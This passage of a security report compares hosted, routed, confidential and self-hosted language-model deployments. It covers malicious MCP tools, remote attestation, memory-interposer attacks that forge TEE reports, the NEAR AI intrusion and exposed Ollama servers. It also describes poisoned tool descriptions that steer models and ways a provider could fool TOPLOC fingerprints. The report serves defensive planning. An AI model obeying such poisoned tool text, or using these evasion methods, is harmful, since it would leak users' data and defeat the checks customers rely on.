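Stores review a plugin at a single point in time, so the first 15 versions of postmark-mcp would probably have passed. Drift's listing on AppExchange did not protect its users either. Iqbal and colleagues suggested that AI platforms host the plugins' code themselves and review every update before it runs. This would make it harder to hide changes, but most companies would still want to host the tools that read their own databases.

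A signature might have shown users that postmark-mcp didn't come from Postmark. It would not have exposed the extra line of code, since the developer could have signed the malicious version too.

As with LiteLLM, users can pin a package to an exact version. Pinning postmark-mcp to version 1.0.15 would have prevented the hidden copies. For remote servers, Invariant Labs recommends saving a hash of each tool's description and checking it before use, and Kraishan recommends asking for fresh consent if the server moves to another host. Both measures would reveal some changes, but the developer can still change what the server does with the data while keeping the same description and address.

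Narrow permissions are the only protection in the table that limits the damage in all four cases. The insurer could let a tool read one mail folder instead of the whole mailbox and enable only the functions it needs, as Microsoft advises. But an integration that needs to read support cases will still expose any passwords in them. Short-lived tokens don't help after a theft if the thief has also taken the refresh tokens, as happened with Drift.

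### The same tools with a self-hosted model

All four failures can also affect an organisation that runs its own model. A poisoned description works on any model that follows it, and postmark-mcp copied emails regardless of which model wrote them. Asana's server could have returned another company's tasks to a self-hosted assistant, although the data would have stayed out of a model provider's logs. The Drift thieves used tokens held by Salesloft, so the location of a customer's models made no difference.

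An organisation whose own program makes the tool calls can read every tool description and keep the tokens on its own systems, whether it hosts the model itself or buys access. In both cases, local tool servers add a risk because they can often read files on the computer where they run. Invariant Labs' fake calculator could steal keys because Cursor had access to the user's files. A hosted assistant connected only to remote tools normally wouldn't have that access.

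## Confidential computing and remote attestation

Customers of a hosted API usually have to trust the provider about which model it runs and who can read their prompts. Confidential computing lets customers verify some of this. The provider runs the model in a trusted execution environment (TEE), which the hardware isolates from the machine's operator, and the customer's program verifies this before it sends any data.

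Ordinary encryption protects data on the network and on disk, but an inference engine has to decrypt a prompt to process it. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is meant to protect the data during that step. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, both TEEs for servers, encrypt a virtual machine's memory with keys that the host's operating system never has. Nvidia offers a similar mode on its H100 and newer graphics processors. Asad and Grunseid (2026) explain in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* that using the processor and GPU protections together covers the prompt, the answer, the KV cache and the model weights, including while they travel between processors.

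### How a customer's program checks a TEE

The check is called remote attestation. Suppose an insurer wants to send medical reports to a company that hosts an open model:

1. The hardware key. The chip's manufacturer puts a secret signing key in each processor and certifies the matching public key.
2. The measurement. When the TEE starts, the processor calculates a hash of the software it loads. Changing a single byte of that software produces a different hash.
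3. The fresh challenge. The insurer's program sends a new random number, so the host cannot reuse an old report from before it changed the software.
4. The signed report. Software in the TEE creates a new pair of encryption keys and keeps the private one there. The hardware signs a report containing the measurement, the random number and the new public key. An Nvidia graphics processor supplies a second report about itself.
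5. The client's check. The insurer's program verifies that the signature traces back to the manufacturer and that the random number is correct. It then compares the measurement with the hash of published code that somebody has inspected.
6. Encryption. The program encrypts the medical report to the new public key. Routers and the host's front-end servers can pass the data on but cannot read it.

If the host had altered the engine to save prompts, the measurement would not match in step 5 and the insurer's program would send nothing. This works only if the program checks the measurement itself and stops when the check fails. Relying on a "verified" badge on the host's website requires as much trust as relying on any other promise. A customer who goes through an ordinary router also gains little, because the router receives the prompt in readable form before it is encrypted for the TEE.

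### What has to be public

A measurement is a long number that is useful only if the customer can connect it to code whose behaviour is known. Cai and colleagues therefore argue that a provider needs open-source serving software and a way for customers to verify hashes of the model weights. Outsiders must also be able to build the published code and get exactly the same hash, because otherwise they cannot tell whether the provider built its program from that code.

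The weights need a separate check because an engine often loads them after the TEE has started. The measured software can hash the weights and refuse to run if the hash doesn't match the expected value. For an open model, the insurer can compare that hash with the hash of a downloaded copy. This would reveal even 8-bit quantisation, which statistical tests of model identity often miss.

With a closed model, the insurer has no copy of the weights to check the hash against. Comparing hashes over time can still expose a silent update, but a hash cannot show that the weights belong to the advertised model, how the developer trained them, or whether they contain a backdoor. An outside auditor could examine the weights in confidence and vouch for a particular hash, but customers would then have to trust the auditor. The same applies to a system message that the provider will not publish.

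### Current services

Apple launched Private Cloud Compute in 2024 to run requests that are too demanding for its phones and computers. It originally ran only on Apple's own chips. In 2026, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that some requests would run in Google's data centres, on Nvidia graphics processors and Intel processors with TDX. Apple publishes all the service's software for inspection, and its devices accept only software that Apple has approved. The design does not allow staff to open a running server, even to fix an outage. Apple said it would phase in the full protections on Google's machines during a preview that summer.

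Google's Private AI Compute does a similar job for features such as Pixel phones' AI tools. It combines AMD's TEEs with Google's own AI chips (TPUs). According to Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025), the company published hashes of the server programs at launch but not the programs themselves, so outsiders could see that a program had changed but not what it did. Google planned to let experts inspect the attestation evidence later.

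Ten consultants from the security company NCC Group spent 100 person-days reviewing Google's system. In their public summary, Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025) describe a different check from the one above. The phone trusts a public key built into its software. One internal Google service holds the matching private key and uses it only for servers that a second internal service has approved after checking their hardware reports. The reviewers concluded that this gives strong protection against a dishonest employee. It does not protect users if "Google, as a whole organization," decides to read their data, because Google could approve a modified server. The reviewers considered this risk unavoidable, since Google also designs the chips that process the data. The same reasoning applies to the Apple servers that use Apple's chips. On Google's machines, Apple requires proof from at least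 two independent vendors for any component that could leak user data if compromised.

Businesses can also rent confidential machines from the large clouds and install their own engine. Google Cloud, for example, offers H100 processors with Intel TDX (*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, 2026). The customer then chooses the software that the TEE measures, which makes the attestation result easier to interpret. Smaller companies, such as Phala and NEAR AI, sell hosted models that already run in TEEs. NEAR AI also handles private requests for the chat service Venice.

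### The cost in speed

The slowdown from confidential computing depends mainly on how busy the machine is and how well the operator has configured it. Cai and colleagues ran an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on one H100 with and without a trusted execution environment. Using the environment reduced output from 117 to 99 tokens per second (15%) with a single request, and from 971 to 943 (3%) with 64 requests at once. In the busier test, the time to first token rose from 68 to 79 milliseconds. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz, 2025) reported throughput losses of 4% to 8% on the H100. These losses shrank as batches and prompts grew.

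Asad and Grunseid measured performance losses of about 1% to 3% on Nvidia's newer B200 with a well-tuned system, and 30% to 40% with standard software and poor settings. Most of the difference came from the way the main processor sends work to the graphics processor. Each instruction took about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode, because the two processors communicate through an encrypted channel. In an artificial test with about 181 instructions per decoding step, each step took 2.6 milliseconds normally and 6.4 in confidential mode. Bundling the instructions into one reduced these times to 2.50 and 2.59 milliseconds.

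Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, so they have an interest in a low figure, but their best results are close to the 3% that Cai and colleagues measured under load. Asad and Grunseid did not test prefill and decode on separate servers, which is how Cloudflare runs them, and they expect confidential mode to be harder to use efficiently in that setup.

### Physical attacks on the hardware

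Intel and AMD encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted text. Suppose a program stores one of 16 possible values at an address. An attacker who can watch the memory and knows when the program stores each value can make a dictionary that matches all 16 to their encrypted text, then use it to identify a secret value the program later stores there. An older Intel design avoided this weakness but could protect only 512 MB of memory, while the current one supports up to a terabyte.

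In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks that use an interposer, a small circuit board placed between a memory module and the server's motherboard.

| Attack | Type of memory | Cost of equipment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | Extracted the key that signs reports for SGX, an older Intel TEE |
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Under €50 | Gained access to memory protected by Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP |
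| TEE.fail | DDR5, used in newer servers | Under $1,000 | Extracted keys that allowed forged SGX and TDX reports, and signing keys from an AMD SEV-SNP machine |

WireTap and TEE.fail only observe memory traffic, while Battering RAM manipulates it. All three need physical access to a server. TEE.fail also requires control of the server's operating system, and takes about three minutes according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025). The server's operator, whom a confidential service is supposed to shut out, could carry out these attacks. So could maintenance staff or a government with access to the data centre, as KU Leuven, the university behind much of the Battering RAM research, points out. Another tenant connecting over the internet could not carry out any of them alone.

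Stealing a signing key is worse than reading one server's memory, because the attacker can then forge reports on other machines. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) did this with keys from a fully updated Intel machine. They ran a web interface for a language model without TEE protection, and it still passed Intel's and Nvidia's checks. They could present a genuine Nvidia report from a different computer, so they did not have to break the graphics processor. A dishonest host could buy one suitable server, extract its key in private and use ordinary servers for its customers.

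Both chip makers consider such attacks outside the protection they offer. Intel (2025) says that one memory-protection mode on its newer processors can help against Battering RAM, but it told Chuang and colleagues that a software update cannot change how current processors encrypt memory. Customers therefore need to know who has physical control of the server. Chuang and colleagues recommend proof that the hardware is in a secure data centre, or a list of approved processors. Apple keeps such a list for the Google machines in its service, in a ledger where it can add entries but cannot alter old ones. A report from an unlisted server should then be rejected, even if its signature is valid.

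Even without a stolen key, a valid attestation report may come from the wrong machine. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on attested TLS, which combines attestation with an encrypted web connection. An attacker could divert a connection to a compromised machine, and the client would wrongly accept it as the intended one after verification. The researchers tested seven ways to tie the report to the connection, and none prevented this attack. The problem affected Meta's Private Processing system for WhatsApp and a product called Contrast.

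An attacker may also be able to learn about a prompt from outside the TEE. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of confidential computing for AI agents, notes that researchers have not systematically studied what a language model's memory accesses reveal when it runs inside a TEE. A TEE also does not hide the sizes and timing of encrypted packets, which still leak information unless the service disguises them.

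### The NEAR AI incident

In November 2026 an intruder got into NEAR AI's confidential service without touching the hardware. The intruder used a flaw in SGLang, which ran on the company's servers, to run code on one of them. NEAR AI had advertised that its trusted execution environments (TEEs) would keep everyone out, including the company itself.

That code ran inside the protected environment, where the engine has to decrypt prompts to process them. NEAR AI said in its 9 November incident report that the intruder could have observed requests on that server on 8 November, including those in confidential mode. The company did not say that the intruder had copied any, or how many requests the server had handled.

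The intruder also used the server to reach other parts of NEAR AI's infrastructure:

- An internal system behind Private Chat, a product that NEAR AI had already retired. The intruder downloaded the names and email addresses of about 100 users, and plan or balance information for some. NEAR AI found no sign of access to stored conversations or uploaded files.
- Eighteen AI agents on an old system that did not use TEEs. The intruder retrieved chat histories, settings and logs.
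- Logs that contained the API keys of two customers.

NEAR AI ended all active sessions, replaced its credentials and took Private Chat offline. It fixed the flaw on all its inference servers and reported it to SGLang's developers. It also notified the users whose accounts or agents the intruder had accessed.

Attestation would probably not have raised an alarm, because the host had loaded the genuine SGLang code and its hash would have matched the published one. That code contained a flaw, and a measurement taken at startup does not change when an intruder later exploits the running program. A TEE would not have prevented the Cloudflare fault either, because the approved engine itself mixed up customers' data.

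Public code at least gives outsiders a chance to find such flaws before attackers do, and attestation can show that a host has installed the corrected version. The insurer's program should stop accepting the hash of any version with a known serious flaw. A service can also limit what an intruder gains from one flaw. Apple's service first reads incoming network data in a separate process, restarts shared inference software often, and keeps attested keys in another virtual machine. An intruder in the inference software might still see current requests, but should have less time there and should not be able to take the keys.

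### Checking the computation instead

A provider could also prove that it ran the right model without a TEE, for example by using a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a calculation is correct without revealing some of its inputs. The provider first publishes a commitment to the weights, a short value that it cannot later match to different weights. With each answer, it sends a proof that the committed model produced that answer from the customer's prompt. The customer can check the proof without seeing the weights, so the method suits closed models, but it cannot show that the committed weights are of good quality.

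The obstacle to using cryptographic proofs of inference is the time needed to produce them. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) tested a system called zkLLM on a seven-billion-parameter Llama model. zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove one run of the model and 2.36 seconds to check the proof. *Towards Secure and Private AI* (2024) reports that producing a proof took about 15 minutes for a 13-billion-parameter model with 2,048 tokens of input, while ordinary inference took less than a tenth of a second per token.

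Newer systems are faster but still limited. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports proofs that take 41 to 59 seconds to generate and less than half a second to check, but they certify the result of training, not a live service's answers. *NanoZK* (2026) divides a model into layers and proves each one separately. Its proofs for the attention part of a layer already needed more than 128 GB of memory at a width of 512, an eighth of Llama-3.1-8B's.

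A cheaper method is to record a fingerprint of the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it calculates for each token. Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025) proposed one in *TOPLOC*. It works on open models, because the person checking must be able to run the genuine model:

1. While generating an answer, the provider looks at the model's last layer every 32 tokens and picks out the 128 largest numbers. Rounding on different hardware affects large numbers less than small ones.
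2. It stores the numbers and their positions as the coefficients of a polynomial, a formula whose curve passes through all 128 points. This takes 258 bytes, about a thousandth of the space that the full set of activations would need.
3. The checker runs the genuine model over the prompt and the finished answer. It already has all the tokens, so it can process them in one pass, as in prefill.
4. It compares its own activations with the fingerprint. The fingerprint fails if more than 38 of the 128 numbers differ in rough size, or if the finer differences are too large.

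When the provider and the checker ran the same model on different hardware or software, at most 28 of the numbers differed in rough size. When the researchers secretly added an instruction to the prompt, at least 67 differed, and when they used a different model, at least 125 differed. TOPLOC raised no false alarms and missed no substitutions in these tests. But one of the main tests used 400 prompts, and a method with a true error rate of 0.7% would have about a 6% chance of making no mistakes in 400 independent trials. Creating the fingerprint added about a quarter of a millisecond per token.

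A fingerprint also makes occasional substitution much easier to catch, because a single failed check exposes it. If a provider sends 1% of requests to a different model, about 300 reliable checks of random answers would probably catch it, whereas the rank-based statistical test would need about a million prompts. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), a project that trained a model on computers belonging to many different people, used TOPLOC this way. It checked random batches of work up to 100 times faster than the computers had generated them, and penalised the owners if a batch failed.

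TOPLOC has gaps that a dishonest provider could exploit. Ong and colleagues found only a small margin between 16-bit and 8-bit versions of a model, so TOPLOC may miss a switch to the 8-bit version, the substitution that saves money with the least visible effect. A provider could also write the answer with a cheap model, then run the expensive model over the finished text in one pass to produce a valid fingerprint. Small changes to the prompt and light fine-tuning are also harder to detect.

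Proofs and fingerprints don't keep the prompt secret, because the provider still has to read it to run the model. In principle, fully homomorphic encryption could keep it secret without a TEE, since it lets a computer process data without decrypting it. Several independent companies could also split the calculation so that none sees the whole prompt. Both techniques can handle small jobs, such as producing a digital signature, but Anderson and colleagues estimate that running a modern AI model takes millions to billions of times more computation.

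## Which risks self-hosting removes and which remain

Even with confidential computing, customers depend on hardware and software that someone else runs. Self-hosting avoids this dependence and removes some of the risks of a hosted API, but others stay the same. An organisation that runs its own server may also leave it open to strangers.

### Four arrangements compared

In this table, self-hosting means that the organisation runs a model on its own hardware and staff reach it over an internal network. Confidential hosting means that the model runs in a trusted execution environment (TEE), which the customer's program checks before using it.

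| Risk | Direct API | API through a router | Confidential hosting | Self-hosting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent change of model | Present: provider decides what runs | Present: router or host can switch | Reduced: customer can check hashes of open weights | Absent: operator loads the weights |
| Outside company keeps or reads prompts | Present: only promises prevent it | Present: more companies see the text | Reduced: hardware shuts out the host | Absent: no outside company gets them |
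| Someone alters answers on the way | Reduced: only the provider and its suppliers can | Present: router can rewrite commands | Absent: encryption ends inside the TEE | Absent: no intermediary |
| Cache timing | Reduced: large providers separate customers | Present: customers may share an account | Present: a TEE does not separate caches | Reduced: only colleagues share |
| Serving fault mixes up requests | Present: strangers share the engine | Present: same engine | Present: approved code can have the fault | Reduced: only colleagues' data can leak |
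| Traffic analysis | Reduced: several providers disguise traffic | Present: router may undo the disguise | Present: a TEE does not hide packet sizes | Reduced: traffic stays inside |
| Stolen API key | Present: works from anywhere | Present: thieves can also target the router | Present: works from anywhere | Reduced: opens only an internal server |
| Flaw in the engine | Present: provider must patch | Present: host must patch | Present: intruder can get inside the TEE | Present: operator must patch |
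| Prompt injection | Present: model reads hostile text | Present: same | Present: same | Present: same |
| Malicious or faulty tool | Present: tool receives data | Present: same | Present: same | Present: same |
| Server open without a login | Absent: provider runs the login | Absent: router runs the login | Absent: host runs the login | Present: one wrong setting is enough |

Self-hosting removes three of the eleven risks and reduces four others compared with at least one hosted arrangement. Engine flaws, prompt injection and bad tools remain, and the open server is a new risk. Self-hosting therefore helps a lot if an organisation's main concern is a provider reading its prompts, but it barely helps against hostile emails.

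### Model servers open to the internet

Ollama, a popular program for running open models, has no login for its local API. By default, it accepts requests only from the same computer (Cornelißen, 2026, *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren*). But one setting opens it to other machines, and so does Ollama's own example for running it in Docker, a common container program. Docker also bypasses a widely used Linux firewall, so an administrator may wrongly believe the server is closed.

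LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026) reports that users have asked for a built-in login since October 2023. Ollama's developers have declined to add one and recommend putting a separate program in front of Ollama to check passwords.

Several teams have counted the servers that outsiders can find. Hou, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*, searched FOFA, an index of internet-connected systems. SentinelOne's *Silent Brothers* describes repeated scans with Censys, a company that maps the internet. The newsletter writer insecurestack, in *EU's exposed AI infrastructure*, used Shodan, an index like FOFA. Cornelißen reports the most recent count, by the security company Rapid7.

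| Count | Date | Ollama servers |
|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues | 20 April 2025 | 155,423 in the index |
| SentinelOne and Censys | 293 days in 2025 | 175,108 in total, of all kinds |
| LeakIX | February 2026 | 12,269 without a login |
| insecurestack | April 2026 | More than 25,000 in the index |
| Rapid7 | 10 November 2026 | 7,675 without a login |

The teams counted different things, so these figures do not show a trend. SentinelOne's total includes every server seen at any time; 36% of them appeared only once, and about 23,000 formed a lasting core. An index can also list one machine many times. In Hou and colleagues' wider collection of 320,102 AI services, 6,206 entries under a single domain led to two internet addresses.

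A server that is visible on the internet may still refuse requests from strangers. Censys' *Ollama Drama* reports that 1,500 of 10,600 servers answered a test question. In *From enterprise chatbots to gooner caves*, Marr found servers by looking for names such as "ai" and "llm" in public certificate records, then sent "Hello" to more than 5,000 that listed a model. About 31% replied, and some replies suggested that the server handled medical data.

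Rapid7 found signs of outside access in the model lists of 4,209 of these servers (54.8%). Some lists contained markers that intruders or scanners had left in June. On 55 servers, model names contained paths to files such as password lists, which shows that someone looked for those files but not that they obtained them. A list without such signs doesn't rule out outside access, because a visitor can delete entries.

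Rapid7 also found that 79% of the open servers listed at least one model that runs in Ollama's cloud. Prompts to such a model go to an outside company, even though Ollama itself is installed on the user's own computer. If the server's owner has signed in, a stranger may also be able to use the owner's account. An organisation that wants only local models therefore has to switch off the cloud features.

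These scans show that thousands of operators have made this mistake and that strangers have found many of their servers. The scans do not measure what share of self-hosting organisations make it, because properly closed servers do not appear in them.

### How quickly attackers arrive, and who patches sooner

*What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) describes 14 decoy model servers that the fraud-prevention company Vectoral put on the internet in October 2026. The first malicious request arrived within five hours, and in four weeks the decoys received 426,832 requests from 11,312 addresses. About three-quarters of the requests only collected information, such as which models were installed. Requests for a model to generate text came from only about 6% of the addresses.

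Attackers also act quickly when someone publishes a flaw. Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33626* (2026) describes an attack on a decoy running LMDeploy, a less common inference engine. The attack came 12 hours and 31 minutes after a warning appeared in GitHub's main database, although the warning had been on the project's own page for three days. Nobody had published a ready-made attack. The attacker tried to make the server fetch its cloud account's credentials.

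That attack used an ordinary chat request with an image address. A login would have kept out strangers, but a paying customer of a commercial host with the same flaw could have sent the same request. Hosted services are therefore at risk too, and their customers cannot see which software version the host runs.

Other parts of a self-hosted system also need patches. *U.S. CISA adds a flaw in BerriAI LiteLLM* (Paganini, 2026) reports that attackers exploited a critical flaw in the LiteLLM gateway within days of its publication in April. In September, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, added another LiteLLM flaw and one in Starlette to its list of flaws under attack, according to eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026). Forkast reports that vLLM, LiteLLM and many MCP servers use Starlette, a web framework. An operator who watches only for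 vLLM's own warnings could miss the Starlette flaw.

A flaw with a high severity score can endanger only servers with a particular setting. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-111391* (2026) describes a flaw in SGLang that scores 9.2 out of 10 and lets a stranger run code, but only if the operator has switched on a debugging port. It affects versions up to and including 0.5.22, so operators who had just updated to that version to fix some of the late-write faults still had to check this setting.

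The evidence on who patches sooner is indirect. A provider can fix all its servers at once, as NEAR AI did in November, although an intruder had already used the flaw. Many self-run servers stay out of date much longer. About 1,000 of LeakIX's 12,269 servers still had a serious flaw from 2024. *The internet's attack surface moves at very different speeds* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives Censys's figures for Jenkins, a self-hosted tool for building software. Only 5% to 9% of exposed Jenkins servers moved to a newer version each month. If the same share of the remaining servers moved each month, 57% to 74% of the original total would still not have moved after six months.

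Such scans detect the most neglected servers, so they probably make self-hosting look worse than it is at a well-run organisation. The relevant comparison is between a particular provider and the organisation's own staff. If nobody on the staff can install an urgent update at a weekend, the provider will probably install it sooner.

### Rented processors bring back a landlord

Many people call a model self-hosted when they have installed it on a rented machine. A third of the open servers LeakIX found were on four cloud networks, AWS, Hetzner, OVH and Contabo. The customer still chooses the model, but the company that owns the machine may be able to read its memory and disks.

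The risk from other customers depends on what the customer rents. A whole physical server keeps other customers off the processor, a virtual machine shares the hardware with them, and a container on a shared machine gives the least protection. A rented machine may also carry a cloud identity with access to other files, and the intruder on Sysdig's decoy was looking for such an identity. Confidential computing can block access by the cloud provider's software, but it can't prevent a physical attack.

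Self-hosting removes the outside hosting provider completely only when the hardware is in a building the organisation controls. The organisation then has to handle repairs, spare machines and physical security itself.

### Cost and quality

Suppose an organisation summarises 500 documents a day, each 20,000 tokens long, and each summary is 1,000 tokens. If one server with eight processors reached the speeds Cloudflare measured for GLM-5.2, it would need about 16 minutes to read the documents and four to write the summaries, so it would be idle for more than 98% of the day.

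This idle time makes self-hosting expensive. Processor rents and token prices change often, so the calculation below assumes round figures of $3 an hour for each rented processor and, for a hosted open model, $1 per million input tokens and $4 per million output tokens.

| Arrangement | Cost per day | Cost per summary |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted open model | $12 | 2.4 cents |
| Hosted closed model at five times the price | $60 | 12 cents |
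| Smaller open model on one rented processor | $72 | 14 cents |
| Large open model on eight rented processors | $576 | $1.15 |

The large rented server would match the hosted open model's price at 24,000 summaries a day, which would keep it busy for nearly 17 hours. The table leaves out the cost of staff and a spare server. One engineer who costs $150,000 a year adds $411 a day, or 82 cents per summary at 500 summaries a day. Self-hosting is cheaper only if the organisation can keep the machines busy or already has them for another purpose.

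A smaller model, with 32 billion parameters, takes about 32 GB with 8-bit weights, so it fits on a processor with 80 GB of memory. If its KV cache needs a quarter of a megabyte per token, as Qwen3-32B's does, each document takes about 5 GB, and the remaining memory can hold roughly eight or nine at once.

The strongest open-weight models, most of them Chinese, are some months behind the best closed ones, but few organisations can run them. On the exposed servers SentinelOne studied, models with 8 to 14 billion parameters were the most common, and 72% of the model files used 4-bit quantisation. These servers are not representative of all self-hosting, but they suggest that the gap in practice is often wider than the gap between the best models.

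A small model may still be good enough for summaries. Experts can compare summaries from each candidate model without knowing which model wrote them, and count serious omissions. If the chosen model makes no serious omissions in 200 documents, its true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, so someone should keep checking its summaries.

### What customers of a hosted API can do

A customer who stays with a hosted API can reduce several of the risks in the first table without the provider's help, but other measures need the provider's agreement.

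- Remove secrets before sending. A local program can replace names and account numbers with placeholders, then put the real ones back in the answer. No such program catches everything. If a document has 30 identifiers and the program misses 1% of them independently, 26% of documents will still contain at least one. Rare details, such as an unusual illness in a small town, can also identify someone without a name.
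- Choose the host behind a router. The customer should allow only named hosts and block automatic switching to others.
- Buy dedicated capacity. This removes other customers from the batch and the cache if the contract promises separate machines. Some products reserve only a certain speed on shared ones. The provider can still read the prompts in either case.
- Pin the model version and rerun tests. A dated version name avoids planned upgrades, but it does not freeze the serving software, which caused Anthropic's faults in 2025. The customer should therefore repeat a fixed set of questions, including some that the model must refuse, and keep the answers.
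- Plant canary tokens. They belong in separate test requests, because a fake password or link in a real document could end up in a summary that someone relies on. The test requests should take the same route as the real ones.
- Negotiate notice and audit terms. The contract should set a deadline in hours for reporting a suspected leak, cover subcontractors, and require the provider to identify the affected requests. It should also require notice before the provider changes the model or adds another company that handles the data.

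A notice clause helps only after the provider has discovered the problem, and the three breached hosts in the Dragos study learned of their breaches from Dragos. Small customers also have little bargaining power and may have to accept an outside auditor's report instead of doing their own inspection.

### What DORA and US health-privacy rules require

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and most other financial firms since January 2025. It covers contracts for digital services, which normally include hosted models. It also covers rented hardware, so an insurer that runs a model itself on rented processors still has to manage an outside supplier.

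Under DORA, a financial firm remains responsible for whatever it outsources. The firm must keep a register of its outsourcing contracts, investigate a supplier before signing, and consider whether the firm is becoming too dependent on one company. The contract must state where the supplier will process data and require the supplier to give notice before changing that location, help after an incident, and return the firm's data when the contract ends.

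DORA sets stricter terms for services that support a critical or important function. The firm and its regulators need rights to inspect and audit the supplier, and the firm needs a tested plan for leaving that supplier. An insurer might reasonably treat a tool that summarises letters as less important than one that decides claims, but it has to assess this and record the result.

The insurer must send its regulator a first report within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. It can hardly complete that report if its provider takes a week to explain what happened, so it has a good reason to agree on short deadlines for the provider in the contract.

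In the United States, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) governs hospitals, health insurers and companies that handle patient data for them. A hospital must sign a business associate agreement with a provider before sending it identifiable records. The provider needs a similar agreement with any subcontractor that receives the records, so if a router passes them to a host, both companies need to be covered. The hospital still needs its agreement even if the provider offers zero data retention (ZDR).

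Encryption does not remove this duty either. Under the US health department's guidance, a cloud company that stores encrypted patient data is a business associate even if it doesn't have the decryption key. By the same reasoning, a hospital should expect to need an agreement with a confidential-computing host or a company that rents it a server.

HIPAA also requires the hospital to assess the risks to its electronic records, including those on machines it owns. A provider that discovers a breach must tell the hospital without unreasonable delay and within 60 days, and the hospital then normally has up to 60 days to tell patients. A patient could therefore wait almost four months, unless the contract sets a shorter deadline. The EU's general data-protection law is stricter, normally giving an organisation 72 hours to report a notifiable breach after learning of it, as Cornelißen notes.

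A hospital can send records without an agreement if it has properly removed everything that identifies the patient. One accepted method is to delete 18 kinds of identifier, including all dates more precise than a year. This method works poorly for treatment summaries, where the order and timing of events matter, unless software first converts the dates to intervals.

### A hospital that summarises patient records

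Suppose an American hospital wants to summarise 500 patient records a day, each about 20,000 tokens long. It already stores the records with a large cloud company under a business associate agreement, and that company also hosts a suitable model. The hospital's small IT department has never run an inference engine and has nobody on duty at night.

The hospital can rule out a router first. It needs only one model, and a router would add another company that could read the records or alter the summaries.

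Prompt injection is equally possible in the other three arrangements, because the records include letters and messages from outsiders. The hospital can limit the harm by giving the model no tools. A hostile letter could then distort a summary but could not make the model send records anywhere. Clinicians still need to check important details against the record.

The remaining risk is that someone sees the records. Self-hosting on the hospital's own hardware would remove the provider and keep other customers' requests off the machine, but the hospital would have to keep the server closed to outsiders and install urgent patches, and it has no staff for that work. Confidential hosting would keep the host's employees from seeing the records, but the hospital would need software that checks the attestation correctly. It would also have to bring in another company if its current cloud doesn't offer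 confidential hosting.

For this hospital, the direct API from its existing cloud company is the best choice. The company already holds the records, so summarising them there exposes them to fewer new people than sending them elsewhere. An intruder or a serving fault could still expose a record during processing. The hospital judges this less likely than a serious mistake by an unprepared IT department, but nobody has measured either risk well enough to prove that judgement right.

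Before starting, the hospital should confirm that its agreement covers the model as well as the storage and that the company will not share prompts with the model's developer. It should turn on zero data retention, put the work in a separate project, switch off streaming and test the model on 200 old records.

Several changes in the facts would lead to a different decision:

- If the hospital had processors of its own and engineers on call, and a smaller open model passed the same test, it should host the model itself.
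- If it kept its records on its own servers, the cloud company would be a new party too. Self-hosting or confidential hosting would then have a stronger case.
- If the records were so sensitive that even one leak would be unacceptable, the hospital should use its own hardware and pay for the staff to run it, or not use a model for them.
- If the cloud company would not include the model in the agreement, the hospital could not send it identifiable records at all.
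- If doctors wanted the model to search email or send referrals, the hospital should run those tools in its own program.
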